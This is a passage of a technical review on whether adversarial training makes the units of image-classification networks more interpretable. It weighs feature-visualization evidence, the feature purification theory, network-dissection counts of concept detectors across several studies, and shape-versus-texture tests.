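The pictures therefore need not conflict with the counts in the previous section. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full ImageNet, with similar results. Their standard and robust ResNet-50s have the same clean accuracies and training budget as those of Chen and colleagues, so the networks may be identical. Either way, robust training of this kind seems to produce both more colour and texture detectors and pictures that are easier to recognize.

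The evidence is visual, however. Engstrom and colleagues neither asked independent raters to name the patterns nor counted how many of the 2,048 components gave a recognizable one. They did choose many of the displayed components at random, which reduces the risk that they picked the best examples.

It is also unclear what can be inferred about a standard unit from a meaningless picture. Gradient ascent follows whatever raises the activation fastest, and in a standard network this can be a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs. The picture then shows that something other than the labelled concept can activate the unit, but the unit's responses to photographs may still be clear. For two randomly chosen robust units, Engstrom and colleagues placed the synthesized image beside the test photographs that activated the unit most, and the same concept appeared in both. A similar comparison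 for standard units would show whether the photographs that most activate them are less coherent than those for robust units.

A clear picture can also leave out a second concept that the unit detects. If a unit responds to both dogs and car wheels, and dogs raise its activation faster, the search may produce a dog every time. Reaching the same pattern from several starting points makes a missed concept less likely but does not rule it out.

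### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that the pictures differ because ordinary training leaves a small amount of many unrelated features in each unit's weights. These traces barely affect the unit's response to natural images, but an attack can exploit all of them at once. Adversarial training removes the traces and leaves the main feature in place.

They prove a version of this for artificial data that follow a sparse-coding model, in which every image is a combination of a few features from a long list:

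$$x = \mathbf{M}z + \xi$$

The features are the columns $\mathbf{M}_1, \dots, \mathbf{M}_d$ of the matrix **M**, which are directions in the space of images, all at right angles to one another. The vector *z* gives the amount of each feature in the image, and ξ is noise. Only about *k* of the *d* entries of *z* are nonzero, where *k* is smaller than the square root of *d*. The correct label is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries, $\sum_j w^{\star}_j z_j$, with weights of similar magnitude.

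The network has one layer of hidden units, each of which fires only if the image matches its weights well enough to pass a threshold. After ordinary training, many units have weights of roughly this form:

$$w_i \approx \underbrace{\Theta(1)\,\mathbf{M}_j}_{\text{main feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j' \neq j} \Theta\!\left(\frac{k}{d}\right) w^{\star}_{j'}\,\mathbf{M}_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

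Θ means "of this order of magnitude", so the unit contains one feature at full strength and a trace of every other feature, at about *k/d*.

A made-up example shows why the traces matter. Suppose there are 10,000 features and each image contains 25 of them, each with a strength of 0.2 or −0.2. Suppose also that each feature has one unit, all the label weights are 1, and a unit that fires passes on its response unchanged. The traces then have a strength of 25/10,000 = 0.0025. Suppose one image's 25 strengths add up to 1, so its correct label is positive. An attacker adds a perturbation to this image with an L2 norm of 0.2, which lowers each of the 10,000 features by 0.002.

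| | Main features only | With dense mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the clean image | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Change caused by the perturbation | −0.05 | −1.30 |
| Output for the perturbed image | 0.95 | −0.24 |

The perturbation changes each feature by only a hundredth of its strength when present. A pure unit responds to one of these changes, so its response barely shifts. A unit with a dense mixture responds slightly to all 10,000, and together they lower its response by 0.052. The responses of the 25 units that fire all shift in the same direction, and together these shifts reverse the network's answer. On natural images, the slight sensitivities of mixed units have almost no effect, because such images contain few features at a time and their effects partly cancel.

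The mixture forms because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds to a unit's weights whatever agrees with the correct labels on average. The label is the sign of the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its label weight, so that sum always agrees with the label. Each training step therefore adds a little of every feature to the unit's weights, and training on natural images does almost nothing to remove the mixture.

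Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training in this setting, even with unlimited data, reaches almost perfect accuracy on clean images but almost zero accuracy under a small attack. Adversarial training then makes the network almost perfectly robust while changing the weights by an amount that becomes negligible relative to their size as *d* grows. Training against a single-step attack is enough to protect the network against every perturbation within the budget.

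The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that features occur independently and that there are no more of them than dimensions, so it does not cover superposition. The researchers raise the units' thresholds on a fixed schedule instead of letting the network learn them. They also start adversarial training from a network already trained in the ordinary way, whereas most robust networks start from random weights. They note that the starting point makes little difference to accuracy in practice. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 against an L-infinity budget of 8/255 reached 46.0% accuracy under attack when it started from ordinary training and 45.7% when it started from random weights.

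To test the idea on real networks, Allen-Zhu and Li trained AlexNet and two ResNets on CIFAR-10. In their main test on ResNet-34, they first trained the network adversarially, then froze all the layers below a chosen one and reset the rest to random weights. They gave the reset layers ordinary training, followed by adversarial training, and compared each unit's weight vector before and after the second stage using the size of the cosine between them:

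$$\theta(w, w') = \frac{|\langle w, w' \rangle|}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors lie along the same line, and 0 means they are at right angles. The theory requires a high value, such as 0.8 or more, between a unit's weights before and after adversarial training, and a low value, such as 0.2 or less, between its random initial weights and its weights after either kind of training. Most units reportedly fit this pattern. During the adversarial stage, ResNet-34's accuracy under attack rose from zero to over 42%, so a fairly small change in the weights greatly improved robustness.

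But they stopped the adversarial stage as soon as accuracy matched that of the first robust network. They explain that with longer training the weights might drift too far for the comparison, and two units might even swap places. The high similarity was therefore measured after only a short period of retraining, and it is weak evidence about two networks trained separately from the start.

Allen-Zhu and Li also rebuilt 100 images as weighted sums of the features in a layer, with a penalty for using many features at once. Robust features needed fewer terms than standard ones to reach the same accuracy. They take this as some support for the claim that robust features are purer. But smoother filters might also do better on this test, since large areas of most photographs vary smoothly, and Chen and colleagues found that the robust AlexNet's first-layer filters are smoother. A good reconstruction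 also depends on the whole set of features, so it does not show that any one of them has a clear meaning.

Pictures from deeper layers provide more direct support. Plain gradient ascent gave much more recognizable images after adversarial training, and stronger training attacks had a larger effect. In one ResNet example, a unit's picture changed from what the researchers call a car plus mixtures to a pure car. The theory accounts for this well, since gradient ascent on an impure unit adds every feature in the mixture, and the sum looks like noise.

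The theory does not establish how clean a robust unit is. Allen-Zhu and Li note that they cannot state exactly which features the network has after adversarial training. Training against a weak attack might leave part of the mixture in place, and even training against a strong one only guarantees that the mixture no longer has much effect on the output. They also call their work "very provisional", since natural images have much more structure than a short list of independent features.

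Removing a dense mixture of thousands of tiny feature traces is also different from separating the few strong responses that usually make a unit polysemantic. In the theory, a unit can contain several features at full strength, and its random starting weights determine which ones. Adversarial training changes the weights only slightly, so a unit that begins with large dog and wheel components should keep both.

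The theory also fits poorly with the label counts. In the example above, purification changes a unit's response from 0.202 to 0.2 when the unit's own feature is present with a strength of 0.2, and the weight vectors before and after have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The same photographs would activate the unit most, and network dissection would almost certainly give it the same label. Yet Chen et al. and Khan et al. found many fewer dog detectors in their robust networks. Adversarial training may still involve purification, but something else must change which concepts the units detect.

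### Labels on adversarial images

If standard units contain hidden responses, an attack should be able to activate a unit with an image that doesn't show its concept. Dong, Su and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017). They made ten adversarial versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each aimed at a different wrong class. For each unit, they then compared the 1% of real images and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

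One unit near the end of VGG-16 responded to bird heads in real photographs. In adversarial images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds. It did not respond to birds in images altered to make the network classify them as something else. Dong and colleagues conclude that such units are "dummy" detectors, which respond to patterns useful for predicting a class rather than to the object itself.

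Engstrom and colleagues provide related evidence for a whole layer. In a standard ResNet-50, they could change one photograph almost invisibly and make the activations of all the layer's units nearly match those for a completely different photograph. In the robust network, they got a close match only by allowing much larger changes than those allowed in training, and the altered photograph then took on visible features of the other one.

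A later, shorter paper with the same title, by Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019), defines how consistently a unit *n* responds to a concept *c* as a probability:

$$\mathrm{consis}(n, c) = \Pr(x \text{ contains } c \mid x \text{ activates } n)$$

A unit that responds to several breeds of dog should get a higher score than one that responds to dogs and buses. The overall measure therefore uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree according to their meaning. If classes *i* and *j* are $d_{ij}$ steps apart in the tree, their similarity is

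$$a_{i,j} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

With σ = 1, the setting in the 2017 paper, classes two steps apart have a similarity of 0.135 and classes four steps apart only 0.0003. The overall score combines these similarities with the probabilities $p_i = \mathrm{consis}(n, c_i)$:

$$\mathrm{consis}(n) = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j\, a_{i,j}$$

A unit's score is the average similarity between the classes of two images drawn at random from those that activate it. If all the images belong to one class, the score is 1. If they are spread evenly over 50 unrelated classes, it is about 0.02.

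For the 2017 paper, five volunteers each compared 2,000 pairs of units and judged which unit in each pair consistently represented a higher-level concept. They agreed with an equivalent score in 84% to 89% of cases. However, the measure favours object detectors by design. A unit for yellow things responds to images from many classes, so it scores low no matter how reliably it detects yellow. In the paper's example, a bird unit scores 0.17 and a yellow unit 0.05. The measure therefore cannot show whether a robust network's extra colour and texture detectors are clean.

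To make units more consistent, Dong and colleagues added a feature-matching term to adversarial training. The 2019 version minimizes the average of

$$\alpha\, \ell(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, \ell(\theta, x^{*}, y) + \beta\, d\big(\phi_\theta(x), \phi_\theta(x^{*})\big)$$

where ℓ is the classification loss. The first two terms train the network to classify both the real image *x* and its adversarial version $x^{*}$. The third penalizes any distance *d* between the features φ that the two images produce, while α and β set the balance. The 2017 version made the adversarial images in ten steps, each towards a chosen wrong class. In 2019 the researchers used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the whole budget ε in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss.

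They then measured the average consistency of the units in the last convolutional layer.

| Average consistency | Real images, standard | Real images, robust | Adversarial images, standard | Adversarial images, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 | 0.0161 | 0.0116 | 0.0121 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 | 0.0287 | 0.0187 | 0.0220 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 | 0.0251 | 0.0133 | 0.0206 |

On adversarial images, ResNet-18's score rises by 55%, comparable to a drop from 75 unrelated classes per unit to 49. AlexNet's score hardly changes. On real images, all three robust networks score slightly lower than the standard ones. The training evidently makes units more stable under attack, but by this measure it does not make their responses to ordinary photographs more coherent. It also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 66.30% to 54.01% for ResNet-18.

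Dong and colleagues also ran network dissection on adversarial versions of the Broden images, and counted the units that still matched some concept.

| Share of units with a label on adversarial images | Any concept | Objects | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 28.6% | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet, robust | 35.2% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| VGG-16, standard | 13.0% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| VGG-16, robust | 40.3% | 17.4% | 14.1% |
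| ResNet-18, standard | 12.2% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 26.7% | 6.8% | 15.0% |

The first column is the sum of the six categories that they report separately. More labels survive an attack in every robust network, but the kinds of label behind the gain differ between networks. In VGG-16, the share of units that detect objects under attack nearly triples. In ResNet-18, it rises by less than one percentage point, and textures account for most of the overall gain. In both versions of ResNet-18, 33.8% of the units have object labels on real images, and an attack removes about four-fifths of these object detectors. The ResNet-18 result supports the first view as much as the second, because the labels that become more reliable are mainly simple ones.

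The single-step training attack may explain part of this. Training against a single-step attack can leave a network open to multi-step attacks, such as the one Dong and colleagues used on the Broden images. They measured consistency on ImageNet with the same single-step method they used in training, so those scores may overstate how stable the units are.

The 2017 results have a related weakness, because the researchers tested the retrained units on adversarial images made to fool the original networks. The units responded to similar content in these images and in real ones, which seems to confirm that they had become true detectors, but they might fail the same test with images made to fool the retrained networks. The retrained ResNet-18 classified 46.42% of the old adversarial images correctly, while a small single-step attack aimed at the retrained network itself reduced its accuracy to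 20.67%.

The feature-matching term makes the cause harder to identify. It trains the network to produce the same features for a real image and its adversarial version, so higher consistency under attack is close to what the training optimizes. The 2019 comparison includes only normally trained networks and networks trained with this term. Adding networks trained adversarially without the term would show how much ordinary adversarial training alone improves consistency.

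### Which units an attack changes

Labelled units seem to be especially vulnerable to attack. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, attacked a standard ResNet-152 with projected gradient descent and measured how much each unit's mask changed. They took the 10 to 100 units in each layer that changed most and compared their average IoU scores with those of randomly chosen units. In most cases the most sensitive units matched human concepts significantly better (*p* < 0.05). The connection was stronger in deep layers, where object and part detectors are common.

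In one of their examples, an attack made the network mistake an airliner for a seashore. The response of an airplane detector fell and that of a beach detector rose. A detector for blue in an early layer responded well to both the original and the altered photograph, probably because blue fits both sky and sea. Attacks can affect colour detectors too. One that made the network mistake a table lamp for a couch weakened a detector for orange.

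If attacks work largely through units with object labels, adversarial training should change those units most. It could make them respond only to the real object, as Dong and colleagues intended, or it could leave the network with fewer of them, as the counts from Chen and colleagues and Khan and colleagues suggest. Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which outcome occurs, because it used a standard network. Their score also averages a unit's IoU over every concept, so a unit that matches several unrelated concepts could count as highly interpretable.

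Using attacks to judge unit labels is partly circular. A deep network can hardly classify a car as a bird unless the units that contribute to "bird" respond more strongly or those that contribute to "car" respond less. Finding that a bird unit fires on the altered car image therefore partly restates the fact that the attack succeeded. A robust network's labels will usually be more reliable under attack simply because attacks on it fail more often. This is useful to someone relying on a label in a hostile setting, but it is weaker evidence about whether the unit has a clearer meaning when nobody is attacking the network.

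### Robustness or smoother gradients

In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) criticize several earlier studies, apparently including Allen-Zhu and Li's, for relying on a few example images, mostly at low resolution. They compared networks numerically on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and found that explanations of predictions were better for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones, judged by their stability, accuracy and simplicity.

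A penalty that makes a network's outputs change less when its input changes produced clearer explanations about as well as adversarial training did. The researchers' own method, which penalizes units for reacting to small random perturbations, worked better than both. They suspect that low sensitivity to small changes is the useful property, and that resistance to the worst possible change matters less. If they are right, clearer explanations and robustness may have a common cause, and adversarial training may use more computation than necessary to make explanations clearer.

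Their scores apply to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to one prediction, and not to individual units. The methods behind these maps use the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, and feature visualization uses the gradient of a single unit's activation. Less noisy gradients can therefore make both kinds of image cleaner, even if the units respond to the same mixture of things in ordinary photographs as before.

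## Whether concept detectors become fewer or only change in kind

Adversarial training could reduce the number of units that match any concept, or it could change only which concepts they match. Summaries of the research often conflate these two claims. Suppose a layer in a standard network has 100 units, of which 40 detect objects, 10 detect textures and 50 match no concept. The layer then has 50 labelled units, meaning units that match a concept. Adversarial training could turn ten object detectors into texture detectors, which leaves 50 labelled units. It could make those ten stop matching any concept, which leaves 40. It could also keep every object detector and turn ten unlabelled units into texture detectors, which gives 60. In all three cases, the share of labelled units that detect objects falls below the original 80%, although the network loses no object detectors in the third.

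### Counts on ordinary photographs

Dong and colleagues published the figures most directly relevant to the total number of concept detectors. In 2019 they dissected their networks with both real Broden images and adversarial ones, and reported the share of units that matched each category. Their robust networks are the ones they trained with a feature-matching term.

| Share of units with a label on real images | Texture | Part | Object | Colour, material or scene | Any concept |
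|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 13.3% | 6.6% | 17.2% | 1.6% | 38.7% |
| AlexNet, robust | 20.7% | 4.3% | 16.4% | 0.8% | 42.2% |
| VGG-16, standard | 11.9% | 10.2% | 34.6% | 5.7% | 62.4% |
| VGG-16, robust | 18.0% | 8.6% | 30.9% | 7.1% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 12.7% | 4.3% | 33.8% | 6.7% | 57.5% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 21.3% | 6.8% | 33.8% | 7.9% | 69.8% |

The last two columns are sums of the published shares, which are valid only if each unit is counted once. Network dissection keeps only the highest-scoring label for each unit, and Dong and colleagues describe no other rule. They don't name the layer, but every share corresponds to a whole number of units out of 256 for AlexNet and 512 for VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which are the widths of those networks' last convolutional layers. If they used those layers, the number of labelled units rises from 99 to 108 in AlexNet,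 from 319 to 330 in VGG-16 and from 294 to 357 in ResNet-18.

None of these three networks has fewer concept detectors after adversarial training. The number of texture detectors rises by at least half in each. The number of object detectors falls from 44 to 42 in AlexNet and from 177 to 158 in VGG-16, and stays at 173 in ResNet-18. VGG-16 seems to trade one kind for another, since it also loses 8 part detectors while gaining 31 texture detectors. ResNet-18 gains 44 texture detectors and 13 part detectors, and the number of its units that match no concept falls from 218 to 155.

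A layer can have more detectors without detecting more concepts, because several units can detect the same one. Broden has only 47 textures, so at least 62 of the robust ResNet-18's 109 texture detectors must repeat a label, compared with at least 18 in the standard network. Repetition is common for objects too. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* notes that up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane". Dong and colleagues do not report unique detectors, so the number of different concepts could have fallen even in ResNet-18.

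### Why the other two studies leave the total open

If Chen and colleagues used no cutoff, every unit has a label, so both versions of AlexNet have 1,152 labelled units. Any fall in object and part detectors must then be matched by a rise in other categories, however the units themselves have changed. Chen and colleagues describe the extra colour and texture detectors as coming "in exchange for" object and part detectors, but this way of counting would make any loss look like an exchange.

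Chen and colleagues may have left out the cutoff. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate textual explanations of neurons, reads the method that way, describing a network dissection label as the concept with the highest IoU. Chen and colleagues may equally have applied the original cutoff of 0.04 without mentioning it, since they say they follow the 2017 method. Their released code should show which they did.

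The cutoff could make a change in the kind of detector look like a drop in their number. Suppose that 60 units in a standard network match "dog" with an IoU of 0.06, and 60 units in the robust network match "brown" with an IoU of 0.03 instead. The total is the same without a cutoff, but with a cutoff of 0.04 the robust network has 60 fewer detectors. Colours are especially likely to cause this because their scores have a low ceiling.

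This may be why the two studies of AlexNet disagree so much about colour. In Chen and colleagues' AlexNet, colour detectors more than doubled after adversarial training, with a clear rise in the last layer. Dong and colleagues found only one colour detector in that layer before adversarial training and one after. Many of their units have no label, so they must have used some cutoff, which would have excluded most colour detectors. If the extra colour detectors in Chen and colleagues' study are mostly weak matches, a recount with a cutoff could show a fall in the total number of detectors, whereas Dong and colleagues found a small rise.

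A unit that drops below the cutoff may still detect its concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) shows the image regions marked by a group of concept detectors in EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The detectors all score below 0.04, so network dissection would not count them as interpretable. They are learned directions in a layer's activations rather than single units, but the cutoff applies to both in the same way.

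Khan and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect with a cutoff, so the total number of concept detectors could differ between networks, but they don't give the totals in their text. The robust network has 28 more colour units than the standard one and 29 fewer units for dogs, cars and cats, so these differences nearly cancel. Whether the total rose or fell depends on the other objects and on the scenes, parts, textures and materials, for which the text has no counts.

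### The three studies side by side

| | Dong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet | CIFAR10 |
| Training attack | one step | seven steps | projected gradient descent |
| Budget | not stated | L2, 3 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
| Labelling method | network dissection | network dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
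| Cutoff | not stated | none stated | not stated |
| Layers | last convolutional layer (inferred) | 5, 12 and 5 layers | last block |
| Loss of clean accuracy, in points | 10.7, 5.6, 12.3 | 16.7, 26.2, 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Change in labelled units | +9, +11, +63 | none possible without a cutoff | not given in the text |
| Change in object detectors | −2, −19, 0 | −28%, −20%, fewer | fewer |

No study reports a fall in the total number of concept detectors, and the evidence for a rise comes from one set of networks. The evidence on object detectors comes from more networks, but the results range from no net loss in one ResNet-18 to the loss of nearly all the dog units in another. The studies differ in so many ways that it's hard to say which difference explains the varied results.

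### Differences in training

Attack strength may explain why object detectors survived in Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, which isn't very robust. A single-step attack that changes each pixel value by at most 1, probably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, cuts its accuracy to 27.56%. Khan and colleagues' robust ResNet-18 reaches 50% against a multi-step attack with eight times that budget, although its task, CIFAR10, is much easier. Training on real images may also help preserve object detectors. Dong and colleagues kept real images in the training loss, whereas Chen and colleagues trained their robust networks only on altered ones.

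The feature-matching term is a further complication because it could increase the number of labelled units regardless of the effect of the adversarial images. Khan and colleagues found that an added term can change this number considerably even without attacks. They trained networks on scenes with a term that rewards a layer for covering many different concepts. The average number of labelled units rose from 106 to 148 in ResNet-18 but fell from 544 to 361 in ResNet-50, while accuracy rose slightly in both. Both changes in the number of units are proportionally larger than any change in the total that Dong and colleagues found.

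Lower clean accuracy does not readily explain the loss of object detectors. If poorer learning caused the loss, the networks that lose the most accuracy should also lose the most object detectors. In Dong and colleagues' results, ResNet-18 loses the most accuracy but has no net loss of object detectors, while VGG-16 loses the least accuracy but loses 19 object detectors. Chen and colleagues' GoogLeNet loses far more accuracy than their AlexNet but a smaller share of its object detectors. However, these are only a few networks with different architectures, and accuracy could still matter within any one of them.

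Ordinary training choices can also produce the pattern that people attribute to adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on scenes without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. The network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than one trained with dropout, but its accuracy was 49.2%, against about 50.0%. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, greatly reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose to 50.5%.

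The length of training may also matter. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares label categories across standard networks and attributes one ResNet-50's more class-specific labels to more extensive training. In that network's last layer, 146 units fall into a dog group. These results are a particular problem for Chen and colleagues' comparison, because the standard networks they downloaded may differ from the robust ones in such training details.

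### Images, small counts and repeated runs

Khan and colleagues trained their networks on CIFAR10's tiny images, most of which show a single animal or vehicle, but labelled the units with Broden's much larger photographs of rooms, streets and landscapes. These photographs differ from the training images whether they are shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels or fed in at a larger size. Shrinking a street scene reduces a dog to a few pixels but hardly changes the colour of the sky, which may favour colour labels. The mismatch can't explain the whole difference between the networks, because the standard one still had 15 dog units when labelled with the same photographs. But the robust network may have units that respond to dogs only when the dog fills the frame. CLIP-Dissect needs no annotations, so relabelling both networks with unused CIFAR10 images would be an easy way to check this.

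Some of the most striking comparisons start from very small numbers. The robust network has 30 colour units and the standard one has only two, a ratio of 15. If the standard network had four, the ratio would halve to 7.5, but the difference would shrink only from 28 units to 26. The difference is therefore the better guide. It is about 5% of the layer's 512 units, which is large enough to matter but does not characterise the layer as a whole.

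Two networks can also differ by chance, because training starts from random weights. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from several random starts and found similar numbers of unique and total detectors each time. Khan and colleagues report 106.33 ± 4.04 labelled units for their standard ResNet-18 scene networks and 544.4 ± 41.02 for ResNet-50. If the ± values are standard deviations over repeated runs, they are about 4% of the mean count for ResNet-18 and 8% for ResNet-50, and two runs would typically differ by about 5% and 11%.

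By that rough standard, the rises of 9% in AlexNet and 3% in VGG-16 could easily be chance. The 21% rise in ResNet-18 is probably too large to be chance, although the spread comes from a different labelling method and different training images. The increase in texture detectors is better supported than the increase in the total, because it is proportionally much larger and appears in all three networks. Dong and colleagues report only one standard and one robust network for each architecture, and Khan and colleagues' counts also come from a single pair.

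### Colour detectors without training

A separate experiment by Khan and colleagues gives a reason to be careful with colour labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10, pruned it by deleting 40% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial random values and repeated the cycle. About 13% of the weights remained after four rounds. After each round, they labelled the units of the reset network before training it again.

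As pruning progressed, more units in the last block matched a concept, while the number of texture units fell. Some units that matched nothing after the first round had become colour detectors by the fourth, although the only change to the network was that more weights were zero. A unit can therefore gain a colour label without any retraining of its remaining weights.

The comparison with the robust network is close because both experiments use the same architecture, training images, block of layers, Broden photographs and labelling method. It suggests that a unit may get a colour label when it has learned little else. The standard network finished training with two colour units, so ordinary training either removes such units or prevents them from forming. Adversarial training could have left some of the robust network's 30 colour units close to their random starting point rather than taught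 them to detect colour.

However, the pruned network is not a pure baseline, because a trained network was used to choose which weights to delete, and Khan and colleagues think this choice encodes part of what that network learned. Their text also does not give the number of colour units in the pruned networks, so readers cannot subtract it from 30. A better baseline would be an untrained network with no deletions, along with one with random deletions. Neither needs training, and Zhou and colleagues already included an untrained AlexNet among the networks they dissected.

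### Studies since 2023

The latest published counts for robust networks seem to be those of Khan and colleagues in 2023. *SemanticLens* and the work on EfficientNet use network dissection or a similar method but do not compare standard and adversarially trained networks. All three studies in the table above use convolutional networks, so their counts may not hold for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and have since become common.

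Some researchers treat the matter as more settled than it is. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) calls it a "common assumption" that neurons in robust models encode human-aligned concepts, especially near the output, although "robust" may mean little more than "reliable" in that paper. The paper uses directions in the layer's activations instead of single neurons, because neurons can be polysemantic and several may represent the same concept. The wider move away from single units may be why nobody has repeated the counts.

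### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive experiment would train standard and robust versions of one architecture from scratch, changing only the perturbation budget. It would test several budgets, allowing perturbations from barely perceptible to large, with several random starts at each. With five networks per budget and the spread that Khan and colleagues report for ResNet-18, a change of about 5% in the number of labelled units would be distinguishable from chance. For ResNet-50, the change would have to be nearly 10%.

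Networks must have equal clean accuracy when their concept detectors are counted. Adversarial training with a small budget may meet this condition without special effort. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) compares a standard network trained on Restricted ImageNet with one adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a pixel value. The adversarially trained network classified 79.0% of clean images correctly, and the standard one 77.0%. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, the figures were 45.5% and 7.0%. The tests appear to have used only 200 images, so the two clean accuracies are practically equal.

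A budget that small may not change the labels much. For larger budgets, researchers could also compare the adversarially trained network with a partly trained standard network of equal accuracy, although the two would then differ in training time.

One method in the same 2020 paper offers a way to separate robustness from adversarial training. It penalizes changes in the maps that show which parts of an image support each class, and omits the usual loss on adversarial images. On Restricted ImageNet, the resulting network had 28.0% accuracy under an attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 7.0% for the adversarially trained network, although its clean accuracy was only 66.0%. If its units also shifted towards textures, the shift would seem to come with robustness rather than with adversarial training specifically.

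Researchers would then apply both labelling methods to each network, using photographs similar to those it was trained on. They should report total and unique detectors in every category at several cutoffs, and the same counts for an untrained network. If the total stayed level at every cutoff while object detectors became rarer as the budget grew, adversarial training would have changed the kind of detector but not the number. If the total fell at strict cutoffs but held at loose ones, the robust units would match their concepts less closely. If the difference in object detectors disappeared when the networks were equally accurate, the existing studies would mostly have measured how well each network had learned its task.

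## Whether a unit's label describes what the unit does

When an image's shape and texture match different classes, Chen and colleagues' robust networks classify it by shape about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for their standard networks, even though the robust networks have more units labeled as texture detectors. Either the test of shape and texture is misleading, or "texture detector" is a poor description of what these units do.

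### The cue-conflict test

The test uses images that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019. An algorithm redraws a photograph of one object with the texture of another, so that a cat, for example, keeps its outline but has an elephant's skin. The network has relied on shape if it classifies this image as a cat, and on texture if it classifies it as an elephant.

Chen and colleagues left out 80 of the 1,280 images because their shape and texture came from the same category. They grouped the networks' 1,000 classes into the test's 16 broad categories and kept only the images for which a network gave one of the two correct answers. That left 669 to 877 images, depending on the network.

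| Share of correct answers that follow shape | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.39% | 25.08% | 22.20% |
| Robust | 65.32% | 65.56% | 70.36% |

These are shares, so a network can score higher by getting worse at texture without getting better at shape. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture has the same share as one with 80% and 20%. They therefore tested shape and texture on separate images. The shape images show an object's contours as white lines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. On each image, a network scores 1 if it ranks the correct class first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on.

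One of their twelve robust ResNet-50s has the same L2 training budget of 3 as Chen and colleagues' networks.

| ResNet-50 | Standard | Robust, L2 budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shape answers, cue-conflict images | 22% | 69% |
| Average score, shape images | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| Average score, texture images | 0.568 | 0.498 |

The robust network is slightly worse at both, and its balance between the two hardly changes. Across all twelve robust networks, the change in balance was not significant (*p* = 0.489), although it was highly significant on the cue-conflict images. On those images, the share of shape answers rose with the L2 budget, from 27% at 0.05 to 74% at 5.

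The two results are compatible. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, note that cue-conflict images measure which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how much it depends on either in ordinary photographs. A robust network could therefore follow shape in a conflict without being better at recognising contours. Kim and colleagues' result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they expected adversarial training not to change the balance and took the lack of change as a sign that their test works.

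Chen and colleagues have other evidence that robust networks depend on shape. They took photographs that both networks in a pair classify correctly and either cut them into patches and shuffled the patches, which destroys the shape, or removed most of the texture.

| Accuracy, standard → robust | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 34.59% → 16.92% | 49.74% → 31.15% | 58.04% → 34.46% |
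| Pure black and white | 20.08% → 35.25% | 43.48% → 44.55% | 16.96% → 53.89% |
| Silhouettes | 7.72% → 9.30% | 10.17% → 24.12% | 3.95% → 22.30% |

The robust networks lose more accuracy than the standard ones when shape is removed and less when texture is removed. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between patches, which might harm robust networks more for some other reason, but the silhouettes don't have these edges. The robust ResNet-50 does much better than the standard one on silhouettes, yet slightly worse on Kim and colleagues' contours. Perhaps robust networks are good at recognising large solid regions but not thin lines, which would fit their smoother early filters.

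The claim that standard networks depend mainly on texture is less certain. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches. Jiang and colleagues reply that the two alterations remove different amounts of useful information. When they matched blurring and distortion for the damage each does, all five standard convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blurring, which suggests that texture matters more. Burgert and colleagues also object that the "texture" in cue-conflict images includes colour and pieces of outline, and fills the background as well as the object. A network that outputs "elephant" may therefore have used something other than texture.

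### Switching off one unit at a time

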